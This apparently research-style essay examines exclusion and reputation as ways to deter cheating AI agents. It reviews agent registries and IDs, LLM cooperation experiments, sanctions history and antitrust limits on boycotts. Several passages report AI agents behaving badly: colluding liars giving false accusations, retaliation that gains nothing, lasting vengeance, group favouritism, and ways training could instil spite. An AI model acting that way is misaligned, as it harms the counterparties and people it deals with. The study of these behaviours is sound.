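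A rule that restarts probation after a sale is hard to enforce. ERC-8004 records every transfer of a token, but an owner can avoid a transfer by giving the buyer the password to the account that holds it. Recorded transfers are also not always suspicious. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with one platform registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed almost all of them on to separate accounts.

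### Agent IDs and their costs

To hold an operator responsible, someone has to know who it is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls for ways to link an agent to a person or company without necessarily making the name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when needed, such as in a legal dispute. Buyers might see only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

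Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to lead adoption, because customers may prefer agents that someone is accountable for, just as passengers prefer ride-sharing drivers whose identity a company has checked. The ERC-8004 figures suggest that registering agents is much easier than creating an identity that others rely on. Only 629 of the registered agents, or 0.4 percent, declared identities on more than one blockchain. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two sets of scores were unrelated, so an agent with a bad reputation on one could start over on the other.

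IDs also create risks for honest users. A record of an agent's dealings can reveal who its user is and what they want, which would help advertisers, thieves and intrusive governments. Someone who steals an ID can make an innocent operator look guilty. Less anonymity may also discourage whistleblowers. The authority that issues IDs can fail too. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

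Newcomers who run agents on their own computers have no provider to issue an ID, so a marketplace that requires one would exclude them or push them toward a large company. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest a simple automated service for issuing IDs, and recommend that agents without one still have access, perhaps with a limit on how often they can act. Such a limit would put unidentified agents on probation, which their operators could avoid by identifying themselves.

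Friedman and Resnick describe a way for newcomers to avoid probation while keeping their names private. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies one identifier per person for each market, without learning which identifier it has certified. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. Because nobody can get a second identifier for the same market, others can trust a newcomer from the first day and exclude a cheater for good. People can still use disposable names, but others will treat those names with suspicion. The scheme works less well for companies, because an owner can register a new company for a modest fee and apply again.

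## What AI agents do when they can exclude

Most experiments with AI agents avoid the problem of identity by giving each agent a name it can't change. They address the more basic questions of whether agents shun a cheat once they know who it is, and whether the prospect of being shunned makes would-be cheats behave better.

### Public gossip among language models

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built ALIGN, a system in which language-model agents play a version of Nowak and Sigmund's donation game. In each pair, a donor can give up c to provide the other agent with a larger benefit b. Agents alternate between donor and recipient, and no pair meets twice, so a recipient can never return a donation directly. Only the two of them see what the donor did. The recipient then posts a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Every agent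 is instructed to maximize its own long-term payoff.

If donors help only agents that have never refused, an agent that gives loses c this round and receives b in the next, while one that refuses keeps c but gets nothing from then on. Giving is worthwhile if δ ≥ c/b. Zhu and colleagues set δ at 0.99, so exclusion is enough of a threat to make giving worthwhile if recipients gain just over 1 percent more than donors lose. Without gossip, later donors can't tell who refused, and a selfish agent should never give. A known last round should also end cooperation, for the same reason as in the prisoner's dilemma.

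The table shows how often agents gave when the game had no fixed end. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem before answering, whereas chat models mostly answer directly.

| Model | Type | Gave without gossip | Gave with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
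| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

The reasoning models behaved much like the calculating supplier of the earlier sections. In games with a known last round, they mostly refused to give, even with gossip, whereas some chat models gave generously even though doing so wasn't in their interest. Reasoning models also gave more when the discount factor was higher. Not all their results were stable, though. Qwen3's average has a standard error of 24 percentage points over five runs, which suggests that cooperation lasted in some runs and broke down in others.

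ALIGN's game is an easy test of exclusion because a donor saves money by refusing to give to a cheat. The agents never had to make a sacrifice to exclude someone, as a buyer does when it drops its best supplier. The scores also imply that each agent had only four turns to give, although the instructions described the game as endless.

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always refused to give and never posted anything. The more often it refused, the less the others gave it. In a harder test, two colluding agents gave nothing, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two liars, because they checked public messages against their own experience. The test had only two liars, whereas one operator on the ERC-8004 registry funded 80 accounts to give perfect scores.

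Free text also worked better than ratings. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and did not say which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Even after learning that 1 was good, several models did worse than with full messages. One likely reason is that a 0, like a lower image score, does not distinguish a justified refusal from cheating.

*CoopEval* is less encouraging about reputation. Letting models see how a partner had behaved toward others sustained cooperation significantly less well than letting the same two models play repeatedly. The models even cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. More detailed histories slightly reduced cooperation. These results may differ from ALIGN's because ALIGN's witnesses pass judgment in words, whereas CoopEval's models had to interpret a record themselves.

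In ALIGN, agents could refuse to give but could not choose their partners. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) let agents cut ties. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, then decided whether to gossip and whether to stay connected. Cooperation collapsed without this system, but with it cooperators formed tight clusters and isolated the exploiters. Zhu and colleagues point out that some of Ren's agents were altruistic from the start, which makes the study a weaker test of how selfish agents behave. Unlike people, the agents also preferred to spread good news about others rather than bad. That could weaken deterrence, since agents have little reason to avoid cheating if their victims rarely report it.

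### Replaying a human experiment

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) had GPT-4o agents repeat an experiment by Feinberg and colleagues in which people contributed most when they could both gossip and exclude. The researchers ran each version of the game five times, with 24 agents in each run. They gave every agent a personality and prompted it to think about what kind of people the others were. These agents contributed more when they could gossip, but being able to exclude others did not increase contributions further.

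Exclusion made a difference only when Cross and colleagues had the agents consider another question before deciding: "What's the best strategy for maximizing your long-term earnings in this game?" The agents then contributed most in the game with exclusion. Their contributions declined over time in the basic game, as people's had, but stayed flat in the game with gossip alone, where people's had fallen. When the researchers instead asked the agents how they felt, the agents contributed more with gossip alone than with gossip and exclusion.

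The match with human behavior therefore comes partly from the prompts, which the researchers adjusted until the results looked right. GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of the 2014 experiment. Still, the effect of the added question makes sense, because exclusion can deter an agent only if the agent takes into account what it would lose by being excluded. GPT-4o apparently didn't do this enough without a reminder.

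Cross and colleagues also let the agents talk before each round, which raised the average group contribution from 35.8 to 38.2 points out of 40. The gain was largest in the first round, before agents had seen how the others behaved.

The same study also tested retaliation. An agent watched someone with $10 refuse to share it, and could pay $2 to reduce that person's winnings by $6. Every agent that wasn't given a personality paid. Among agents given personalities, 65 percent paid if a future partner would find out, and 49 percent paid even when nobody would find out and they had nothing to gain. The agents were imitating people, so the results are weak evidence of what GPT-4o does in its own role, but they suggest a risk in asking a model to negotiate like a human.

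### Paying to reward or punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether models would pay to enforce cooperation when they weren't playing human characters. Seven agents played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. It then decided how much of 20 tokens to put in its group's pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. Members of the first group could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards, which gave the target one token for each token spent, and punishments, which took away three.

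In the human experiment that this design copies, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every model rewarded more than it punished, with between 0 and 0.88 punishments per reward.

Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, but each unit of punishment destroys four tokens, including the one the punisher spends. If nobody punished, an agent would therefore earn, on average, 40 tokens a round plus 0.6 for each token contributed. The last column shows the loss, which is this amount minus actual earnings.

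| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Earnings per round | Implied loss to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 37.0 | 10.6 |

GPT-4o's groups earned the most, although Llama's contributed far more, because they hardly ever punished. The o3-mini agents would have done better if nobody had contributed or punished at all. (Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of that version, so its figures are less certain.)

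The reasoning models generally contributed less than the others, and o1-mini agents contributed five tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time. Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models worse at cooperating. Zhu and colleagues disagree, because in their experiment reasoning models cooperated when a good reputation benefited them.

The two findings are compatible. Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' names every round, so no agent could build or lose a reputation, and free-riding was often the profitable choice. On this reading, exclusion would probably deter reasoning agents, provided that others can recognize them. Not all reasoning agents behave like calculating free riders, though. At its lower reasoning settings, o3-mini kept contributing about ten tokens whatever happened.

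### Shunning by group

Agents might also shun another agent because of its group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested this on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named teams spent ten rounds dividing points between a teammate and a member of the other team. In a series of separate decisions afterward, each agent could divide ten points between two others or keep some for itself.

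Team names alone had a modest effect when agents could keep points for themselves. The twelve most susceptible OpenAI models gave a teammate a median of about 6 points more than an outsider when they could not keep any points, and about 2 more when they could. What agents had seen in earlier rounds had a larger effect, adding about 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It also affected how agents treated strangers with the same team names.

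Chen then replaced the ten rounds with invented histories. Favoritism nearly disappeared when everyone in the history had shared equally, and it reversed when the agent's own team had favored the other team. Chen concludes that the agents were copying the behavior they saw rather than forming an attachment to their team.

In one of these histories, a particular teammate had been stingy to the agent and a particular outsider generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favored the generous outsider, while the four smallest favored the stingy teammate. A marketplace full of small, cheap models might therefore exclude an honest supplier because it shares a label with dishonest ones. Stronger models can show a different weakness, favoring teammates after reading a history in which both teams favored their own. GPT-6 Astra did so by 5.6 points, although it split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies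 after ordinary play. Opus 5.5 did so by only 0.8 points.

When a teammate was caught cheating in a tournament, the cheat's share fell to zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, while other teammates received about as much as before. On 14 models, almost every agent also gave up a point to disavow the cheat publicly. Among the Claude models, every Haiku 4.5 agent did so, but only 12 percent of Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Opus 5.5 agents did. If the rest of the team excused the cheat, disavowals fell by more than half on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3.

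Chen also studied agents as victims. For five rounds, two teammates targeted the agent while the rest of the team went along with it. Victims on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models responded by keeping eight or nine of their ten points rather than giving them to the other team. When they could give up three points to change teams and a neutral team was available, at least 92 percent did so on 14 models. This is fairly pure disengagement, but victims had no way to take points from anyone, so the game can't show whether they would have preferred to retaliate.

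An apology, a return of the stolen points and a public reprimand from the rest of the team all helped repair the victim's relationship with the team, and the reprimand usually worked best. But on the stronger models, victims still gave the two offenders almost nothing 15 rounds after the mistreatment ended, even if the offenders had returned everything. A supplier that expects such treatment has little reason to make up for its missing crates. On 11 models, agents also put newcomers on what amounted to a harsh, unplanned probation, giving a newcomer about 1 point and an established teammate about 9.

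### How much depends on the instructions

Small changes in prompt wording can change these results considerably. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of past rounds on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to zero. The effect persisted in the nine stronger models under every wording.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sensitivity in small open models. Eight agents on a network could each pay 5 cents per neighbor to give every neighbor 10 cents, and could add or drop links between rounds. They cooperated 65 percent of the time under neutral instructions and 93 percent when told to maximize society's wealth. Telling them to maximize their own wealth also raised cooperation, to 89 percent. This instruction may have made the agents think about keeping their neighbors, or they may simply have reacted to the wording.

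Most of these prompts also reveal what kind of situation the agent is in. Fardnia's agents read that they were playing a public goods game and had to answer "co" or "def", for cooperate or defect. A model trained on thousands of papers about such games can predict what people expect of it. The catering firm's agent sees only an invoice for forty crates and a delivery of thirty, and has to infer that this might be cheating.

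The payoffs are unrealistic too. No agent could spend its points, and none had an employer that would lose money if it dropped a good supplier. Most of the models are out of date. Chen's study includes much newer ones, and it found that GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 often behaved differently from older models, so results for GPT-4o or o1-mini may not apply to newer models. Evidence from real deployments is scarce. On the ERC-8004 registry, the closest to a live test, agents rarely rated one another.

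### Agents that learn to exclude

Some earlier studies avoid the influence of wording by using reinforcement learning, in which agents start with no knowledge of language or norms and learn from rewards by trial and error. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) had two agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 200,000 ten-round episodes. Each agent learned both whether to cooperate and whether to stay connected to the other. Each got 1 if both cooperated, and 0 if both defected or they were disconnected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1.

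When both agents learned from scratch, they ended up defecting whether or not they could disconnect. The researchers then fixed one agent so that it always cooperated. The other agent learned to exploit this cooperator when it couldn't leave. When the cooperator could leave in every round, it learned to be selective, choosing to connect 63 percent of the time after the other agent had cooperated and 40 percent after a defection. Mutual cooperation then emerged, and it recovered after a dip midway through training. Being able to leave only every second round was not enough to produce mutual cooperation.

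Ueshima and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they fixed one agent to always disconnect from defectors but let it learn whether to cooperate. Cooperation did not emerge, because two defectors earn 0 whether or not they are connected, so neither loses anything when the other leaves. Disconnecting can deter a defector only if the agent would otherwise have cooperated with it.

Wu and Silva (2026) added gossip to this kind of learning in *Gossip Agents*. Fifteen agents played a prisoner's dilemma in random groups of five, formed opinions of the agents they met, and averaged those opinions with those of others nearby. They cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds, while agents without reputations always defected. But Wu and Silva rewarded agents directly for having a good reputation. Defecting earned an agent 1 more per round than cooperating, and moving from the worst reputation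 to the best was worth 2, so the reward could have produced cooperation even if no agent shunned another. Wu and Silva also assumed all gossip was truthful.

A second game, Harvest, reveals more about who bears the burden of exclusion. Ten agents gather apples, which stop growing back wherever the agents pick them all. An agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another from play. This damages the attacker's reputation only if the target is in good standing. Agents with reputations gathered more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 for agents without them.

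Sharing opinions with the whole population gave the largest harvest but made earnings less equal, while sharing them only with nearby agents kept most of the gain without the inequality. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation everywhere may be removed repeatedly, which could make its reputation harder to recover. Baier and colleagues saw a similar stigma among people.

### A planner that kept defectors connected

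In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) used a learning agent to organize a group of people rather than to play the game itself. Groups of 16 participants played 15 rounds of a network game for real money, with the same 5-cent cost and 10-cent benefit per neighbor that Fardnia and colleagues later used. After each round, a planner recommended which links to make or break, and participants could accept or refuse. The researchers trained one planner on simulated players and compared it with simpler methods. About 70 percent of participants cooperated at the start.

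| How the planner handled links | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| Never recommended changes | 42.8% |
| Recommended changes at random | 57.0% |
| Separated defectors from cooperators and linked cooperators together | 61.2% |
| Used what it had learned in simulation | 77.7% |

Separating defectors from cooperators was the method closest to exclusion, and it only slowed the decline. The trained planner almost always broke links between two defectors, but left each defector with a few neighbors, nearly all of them cooperators. It recommended cutting few links between cooperators and defectors at first, and more as the game went on.

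McKee and colleagues turned this pattern into a simple rule and tested it on another 224 people. The chance that the rule would recommend breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector rose from about 5 percent in the first round to 72 percent in the last. The rule worked as well as the trained planner. Groups with equally dense networks but no special treatment of defectors became less cooperative over time, so extra links alone don't explain the result.

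Fear of losing money doesn't explain it either, because defectors under the trained planner never earned less on average than cooperators. McKee and colleagues suggest that people may have responded to fairness or to their neighbors' example. An agent that only maximizes its payoff would have kept defecting. Language models might be more receptive than that, since Chen's agents copied generosity as well as favoritism, but McKee and colleagues tested the planner only on people.

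## Aggressors that exclusion cannot deter

An agent that cares only about its payoff will hold back from an attack if it expects exclusion to cost it more than the attack brings in. Exclusion therefore deters such an agent only when

p × V > G,

where p is the chance that others identify the aggressor and exclude it, V is today's value of the dealings it would lose, and G is its gain from the attack.

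A vegetable supplier with a δ of 0.9 gains 2 from a short delivery. If exclusion would cut its income from 3 a week to 1, V is 18, so the threat of exclusion deters it when p is above one in nine. An aggressor can lower p by using new names, but the threat can also fail when everyone knows who the aggressor is.

### Six ways the threat fails

| The aggressor | Example | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
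| Wants nothing from the victim | A prankster's agent floods the catering firm's order system | Involve someone it does need, such as its hosting company |
| Can do harm without the victim's consent | A supplier breaks into the firm's system to read competitors' prices | Denial, such as limits on what each account can see |
| Plans one large final gain | A supplier takes payment for a whole season and disappears | Pay on delivery, or hold a deposit |
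| Has equally good partners elsewhere | A supplier has a waiting list of other buyers | Report the cheating to those buyers |
| Is indispensable to the victim | Only one supplier can deliver on Sundays | Keep a second supplier ready |
| Can trade with other outcasts | Expelled suppliers open their own marketplace | Offer each of them a way back |

When an aggressor wants nothing from its victim, V is zero, and even guaranteed exclusion will not deter it. The victim needs help from someone the aggressor depends on. A hosting company that shuts down a prankster's agent takes away something the prankster values, and the company has its own reason to act if the attack broke its terms of service.

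Refusing to deal protects the victim from further short deliveries, but not from a break-in. The prospect of exclusion may still restrain an intruder that has honest business to lose, but the firm would be unwise to rely on this.

A supplier may build a good record to prepare for a fraud. The supplier above loses 18 if the marketplace expels it, so it does best to stay honest until a single fraud would gain it more than 18, which is nine times what it makes from an ordinary short delivery. A buyer that pays for a season in advance may give it that chance. A supplier that is about to close has almost nothing to lose from expulsion, so a much smaller gain will tempt it.

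An aggressor with good alternatives has less to lose from exclusion, just as it has less to lose when one buyer leaves. An indispensable supplier has plenty to lose, but it doubts that the firm will ever drop it. The firm can make its threat to leave believable by giving a tenth of its orders to a second supplier, even at a slightly higher price.

Expelled agents earn more if they form a bloc. If the supplier could make 2.5 a week in the bloc instead of 1, V would fall from 18 to 4.5, and p would have to exceed 0.44. However, a bloc full of cheats should do badly, because they have to trade with each other. The danger is greater when the bloc includes reliable traders that the group expelled by mistake or for something trivial. A clear route to readmission draws those traders back and leaves the bloc with the worst traders.

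### Threats

Suppose an agent demands 10 from the catering firm and threatens to flood its order system on the day of a large wedding. The attack would cost the firm 30 and the threatener 1. Paying would save the firm 20 this time but teach the threatener that threats work.

If the firm refuses to pay, the threatener gains nothing from the firm by attacking it. It may attack anyway to frighten its next victim, and refusing to do business with it won't prevent that. If one victim in five pays 10, and attacking each of the other four costs the threatener 1, it makes an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 per threat.

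Unlike refusing to pay, exclusion can take away a threatener's honest trade. If that trade is worth 18, a one-in-fifteen chance of losing it cancels the average profit from threats. Reports also help, because victims may find it easier to refuse when they know others are refusing. Once fewer than one victim in eleven pays, the threats lose money even without exclusion.

If a marketplace permanently expels an agent for making a threat, the agent has nothing left to lose by carrying it out. If it expels agents only for attacks, an agent whose victims always pay loses nothing by making threats. A better rule is to suspend an agent for a threat and expel it for an attack. The supplier above would lose about 4.9 from a three-week suspension and still have about 13.1 left to lose.

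Exclusion does not deter an anonymous outsider with no honest trade to lose, an agent that wants the harm for its own sake, or an agent demanding a payment worth more to it than membership. Against these, the firm needs denial, such as a second way to take orders, and possibly the police. Refusing to pay is still worthwhile in these cases because it removes the profit.

### Outcasting among states

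States are a useful large-scale test of exclusion because there is no world police force. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that international law relies mainly on outcasting, a form of exclusion that nonviolently denies rule-breakers the benefits of social cooperation and membership. Medieval Iceland had no king or police to enforce its laws, so ordinary people enforced them, mainly by refusing to cooperate with outlaws.

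Sometimes an organization excludes its own members. For example, the World Health Organization can suspend the voting rights of a country that doesn't pay its dues. More often, other states exclude the offender. When the World Trade Organization finds that a country has broken its trade rules, the injured country may withdraw trading privileges from the offender up to an approved amount.

Rules about shared goods need a penalty other than retaliation in kind. A country that produces too many ozone-depleting chemicals harms everyone, and other countries would add to the damage if they responded by producing more. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits these chemicals, allows its members to suspend a violator's right to trade in them. This gives members a way to deal with an aggressor that wants nothing from its victim, because the treaty creates a benefit that they can withdraw.

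Hathaway and Shapiro also describe cases where outcasting is weak:

- Burma, when they wrote, was already so isolated that other countries had little cooperation left to withdraw.
- Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year. It had not done so by 2011. The United States supplied 58 percent of its imports, so Antigua had more to lose than to gain.
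- Under a treaty on pollution from ships, a port can forbid a substandard tanker to sail. The crew can simply leave, so the port may need force to stop them.

The tanker case shows why break-ins are hard to deter by exclusion. A boycott doesn't need the target's cooperation, because others only have to stop trading with it. But a target ordered to stay in port, or out of a computer system, can disobey unless someone physically stops it.

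### The record of economic sanctions

Most of the statistical evidence comes from economic sanctions. They are an imperfect test of exclusion because governments often freeze assets as well as refusing to trade, and usually want to reverse something that has already happened rather than deter it.

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 sanctions cases that began between 1914 and 2000. They gave each case one score from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning side achieved its goal and another for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, which requires at least a 3 on both. Sanctions could therefore count as successful if they contributed modestly to a goal that was only partly achieved. Some cases had several goals or targets, so there were 204 attempts in total.

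| Goal | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a political prisoner | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratization | 80 | 31% |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change, such as giving up territory | 33 | 30% |
| All goals | 204 | 34% |

The pattern roughly fits the condition above. A government may lose far more by giving up power than by freeing a prisoner. Sanctions also succeeded in 46 percent of attempts against countries on friendly terms with the sanctioning side, and in 19 percent against hostile ones. Friendly countries usually have more trade and aid to lose. Seven of the nine successes against hostile countries also involved military force or the threat of it. But trade alone explains little, since the sanctioning side accounted for an average of 33 percent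 of the target's trade in successful cases and 29 percent in failed ones.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, challenged an earlier edition of the study, which had counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape concluded that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the 40. In eight others, he found no evidence that the target had made the demanded concession. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were indeterminate. That left five successes, or about 4 percent of all cases.

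Much of the gap arises because Hufbauer and colleagues credit sanctions that helped alongside other measures, whereas Pape asks whether sanctions alone can change a government's political behavior. If sanctions have to work alone, Pape's figure is more relevant, and it is discouraging. Pape argues that governments hold out because nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, modern states can find substitutes for the goods they lose, and rulers can shift the hardship onto their opponents.

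A vegetable supplier is less able to do any of this. Pape also leaves out purely economic disputes, in which he accepts that economic pressure can be useful. The record of sanctions therefore probably understates how well exclusion works in ordinary trade, where the aggressor wants money and loses it when excluded.

#### Threats that never had to be carried out

Newer databases are much larger. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, use one that covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Of the 455 that aimed to defend human rights, about 40 percent ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a negotiated settlement and 15 percent in failure, while the other 40 percent were still in place. These figures look better than the older ones, but they come from official documents and announcements by the countries that imposed the sanctions, which may overstate how well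 the sanctions worked.

A bigger difficulty is that governments often impose sanctions only after the threat of them has failed. Suppose that 100 governments are threatened with sanctions and 50 give in at once. The other 50 are sanctioned, and 15 of them eventually give in. A study of only the sanctions that took effect would show a success rate of 30 percent, although the policy as a whole worked 65 percent of the time. The study would leave out the governments most sensitive to exclusion, because they gave in before sanctions were imposed.

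Felbermayr and colleagues report that when researchers count threats as well as imposed sanctions, targets change their policies in more than half of cases. This count still omits governments that behaved well because they expected sanctions, without being threatened. It may also include some that would have changed course anyway.

A marketplace could make the same mistake by judging the threat of expulsion only from the suppliers it has expelled, since those are the ones the threat failed to deter. It would learn more by comparing how often suppliers cheat in similar marketplaces with and without an expulsion rule.

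The same reasoning helps explain why governments impose sanctions they expect to fail. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that a government has to carry out some of its threats to keep the rest believable. The catering firm might likewise cut off a stubborn supplier so that the others believe its threats.

#### Partners elsewhere and rival blocs

Russia still had other trading partners when many countries imposed sanctions on it after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, estimate that its trade with the sanctioning countries fell by about 24 percent relative to its trade with others. But Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey seems to have become cheaper, even after allowing for the trade that sanctions diverted to them. Yalcin and colleagues think Russia may have gained overall, though they urge caution about the estimates.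 China and India bought close to 75 percent of Russia's crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26 percent in 2021.

Iran shows how excluded actors begin to build their own systems. The Atlantic Council's *Inside Tehran's toll booth* (2026) describes how, in 2012, sanctioned Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Many regained access in 2016, but sanctions narrowed Iran's options again after 2018. Iran concluded that it couldn't rely on normal channels, and it now uses front companies, informal money transfers and cryptocurrency. It has also linked its bank card system to Russia's.

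The prospect of readmission keeps outcasts from forming a bloc only if they can count on staying in once they behave. If a marketplace readmits a supplier and then expels it again over a dispute it had no part in, the supplier will invest in other outlets.

Cryptocurrency also makes it harder for banks to exclude sanctioned parties. Hindustan Times' *How rogue nations are using cryptocurrencies to evade sanctions* (2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Chainalysis that cryptocurrency addresses linked to sanctioned parties received over $100 billion in 2025, almost eight times the 2024 total.

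Governments often respond by threatening those who still deal with the excluded country. The French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in penalties for processing transactions for countries under US sanctions. Ma (2026), in *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*, reports that the threat of US sanctions has slowed payments across the Chinese-Russian border, as Chinese banks check transactions more strictly and route them through intermediaries. Felbermayr and colleagues cite research finding that this kind of pressure on other countries cost Cuba significantly more than US sanctions did directly.

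Such pressure can be very effective, but it coerces bystanders and is mainly available to the powerful. A small catering firm, unlike a dominant marketplace, can't frighten a supplier's other customers. Persuading others to join voluntarily is a gentler way to reduce an outcast's options, and Felbermayr and colleagues find that sanctions by several countries together have significantly stronger effects than sanctions by one. Winning such support is becoming harder for Western governments, and IAI, an Italian research institute, finds that cooperation on sanctions is declining steeply.

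### When exclusion works too well

A group strong enough to exclude an aggressor can also exclude an honest competitor. The FTC, a US competition regulator, says that any company may refuse on its own to do business with another, but that an agreement among competitors to refuse may be illegal, especially if together they have market power.

The FTC has challenged several such boycotts. In one case, a national toy retailer got toy makers to agree not to supply a full range to low-priced club stores, which made it hard for customers to compare prices. In another, Californian car dealers boycotted a newspaper to stop it from telling readers how to use wholesale prices when buying a car. The targets threatened the boycotters' profits by helping customers pay less, but none of them had cheated anyone.

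The FTC also considers a purchasing manager whose supplier always delivers late and who has heard that other companies have dropped it. The manager may recommend doing the same, as long as the decision isn't part of an agreement with competitors. The catering firm can therefore read reports about its supplier and decide for itself. It takes a greater legal risk if it agrees with competitors to refuse everyone on a shared blacklist.

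This distinction may be hard to apply to AI agents. If competing buyers all use software that automatically refuses anyone on the same list, it is unclear whether each has made its own decision. Official advice is also changing. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports that the US government withdrew its long-standing guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and that the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. As a precaution, a blacklist could publish its evidence and let each buyer decide how to use it.

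A group can also harm itself by excluding too many of its members. In *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues simulated 90 agents climbing out of a pit with 60 levels. The agents must defeat an enemy on each level, and then they share the weapons, shields and potions they find. Agents that hide instead of fighting are safer for the moment but leave the group weaker. The only penalty for breaking the group's rules is losing access to the shared equipment for a number of levels.

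When every offense carried the same penalty, groups got furthest with an exclusion of about four levels. With seven or more, they did as badly as with no exclusion, because too many agents lacked the equipment to fight. Blackledge and colleagues then tried penalties that start at one level and grow by one with each repeated offense. Raising the maximum penalty beyond five levels then did not make groups do worse. An agent has to serve 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 levels of exclusion before it faces a five-level penalty, and it can collect equipment between exclusions.

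The simulation is weak evidence about deterrence, since groups may have done better mainly because the equipment went to agents that used it. Still, a marketplace that expels suppliers for every late delivery could similarly harm itself by running short of vegetables.

Too many expulsions also weaken the threat of further ones. Suppose buyers leave as the marketplace's selection shrinks, and an honest supplier's profit there falls from 3 to 2 a week. If the supplier can still earn 1 elsewhere, expulsion now costs it 9 instead of 18, so the marketplace must catch twice as many cheats to deter it from cheating. The growing number of expelled suppliers also makes a rival marketplace more attractive.

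Hathaway and Shapiro see the same danger among states, where too much outcasting can bring down the cooperation it is supposed to protect. They suggest this may be why most modern outcasting arrangements require some form of adjudication first. A hearing slows the process and often limits the penalty. In a marketplace, it could also help establish whether the ten missing crates had really spoiled on the road.

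## Deterring without wanting to harm

An agent that enjoyed seeing cheats suffer would always drop a cheating supplier, even when this was expensive, and suppliers that knew this would have a strong reason to be honest. But it might also hurt suppliers when doing so protected nobody. A developer would want an agent that excludes cheats just as reliably but doesn't enjoy their suffering.

### Spite and how training could produce it

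Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. A buying agent that sabotages a supplier only to get better deliveries is retaliating, but it isn't spiteful, because it would stop if a polite letter worked as well. Spite can be general, target a particular group, or take the form of vengefulness, which targets those the agent thinks have wronged it or broken a norm. Exclusion could easily hide vengefulness, because a vengeful buyer and a prudent one would both stop ordering from a supplier that cheats.

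A spiteful agent is more willing to risk a destructive conflict, since it counts the other side's losses as a gain. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents will generally try to preserve them, so preventing spite early might help even if the developer fails to give the agent good values in other respects. They describe four ways in which training could produce it:

- Spite can work as a commitment device. If others can tell that an agent would accept large losses to hurt them, they give in to it more often, and training then rewards the spite.
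- Spite can lead directly to a high score. If training keeps only the best agent in each group, lowering the others' scores helps as much as raising one's own.
- An agent can pick up spite from people, for instance by imitating negotiators who retaliate even when they gain nothing.
- An agent can generalize badly from something useful. Having learned to punish where this deters cheating, it may go on punishing where it deters nobody.

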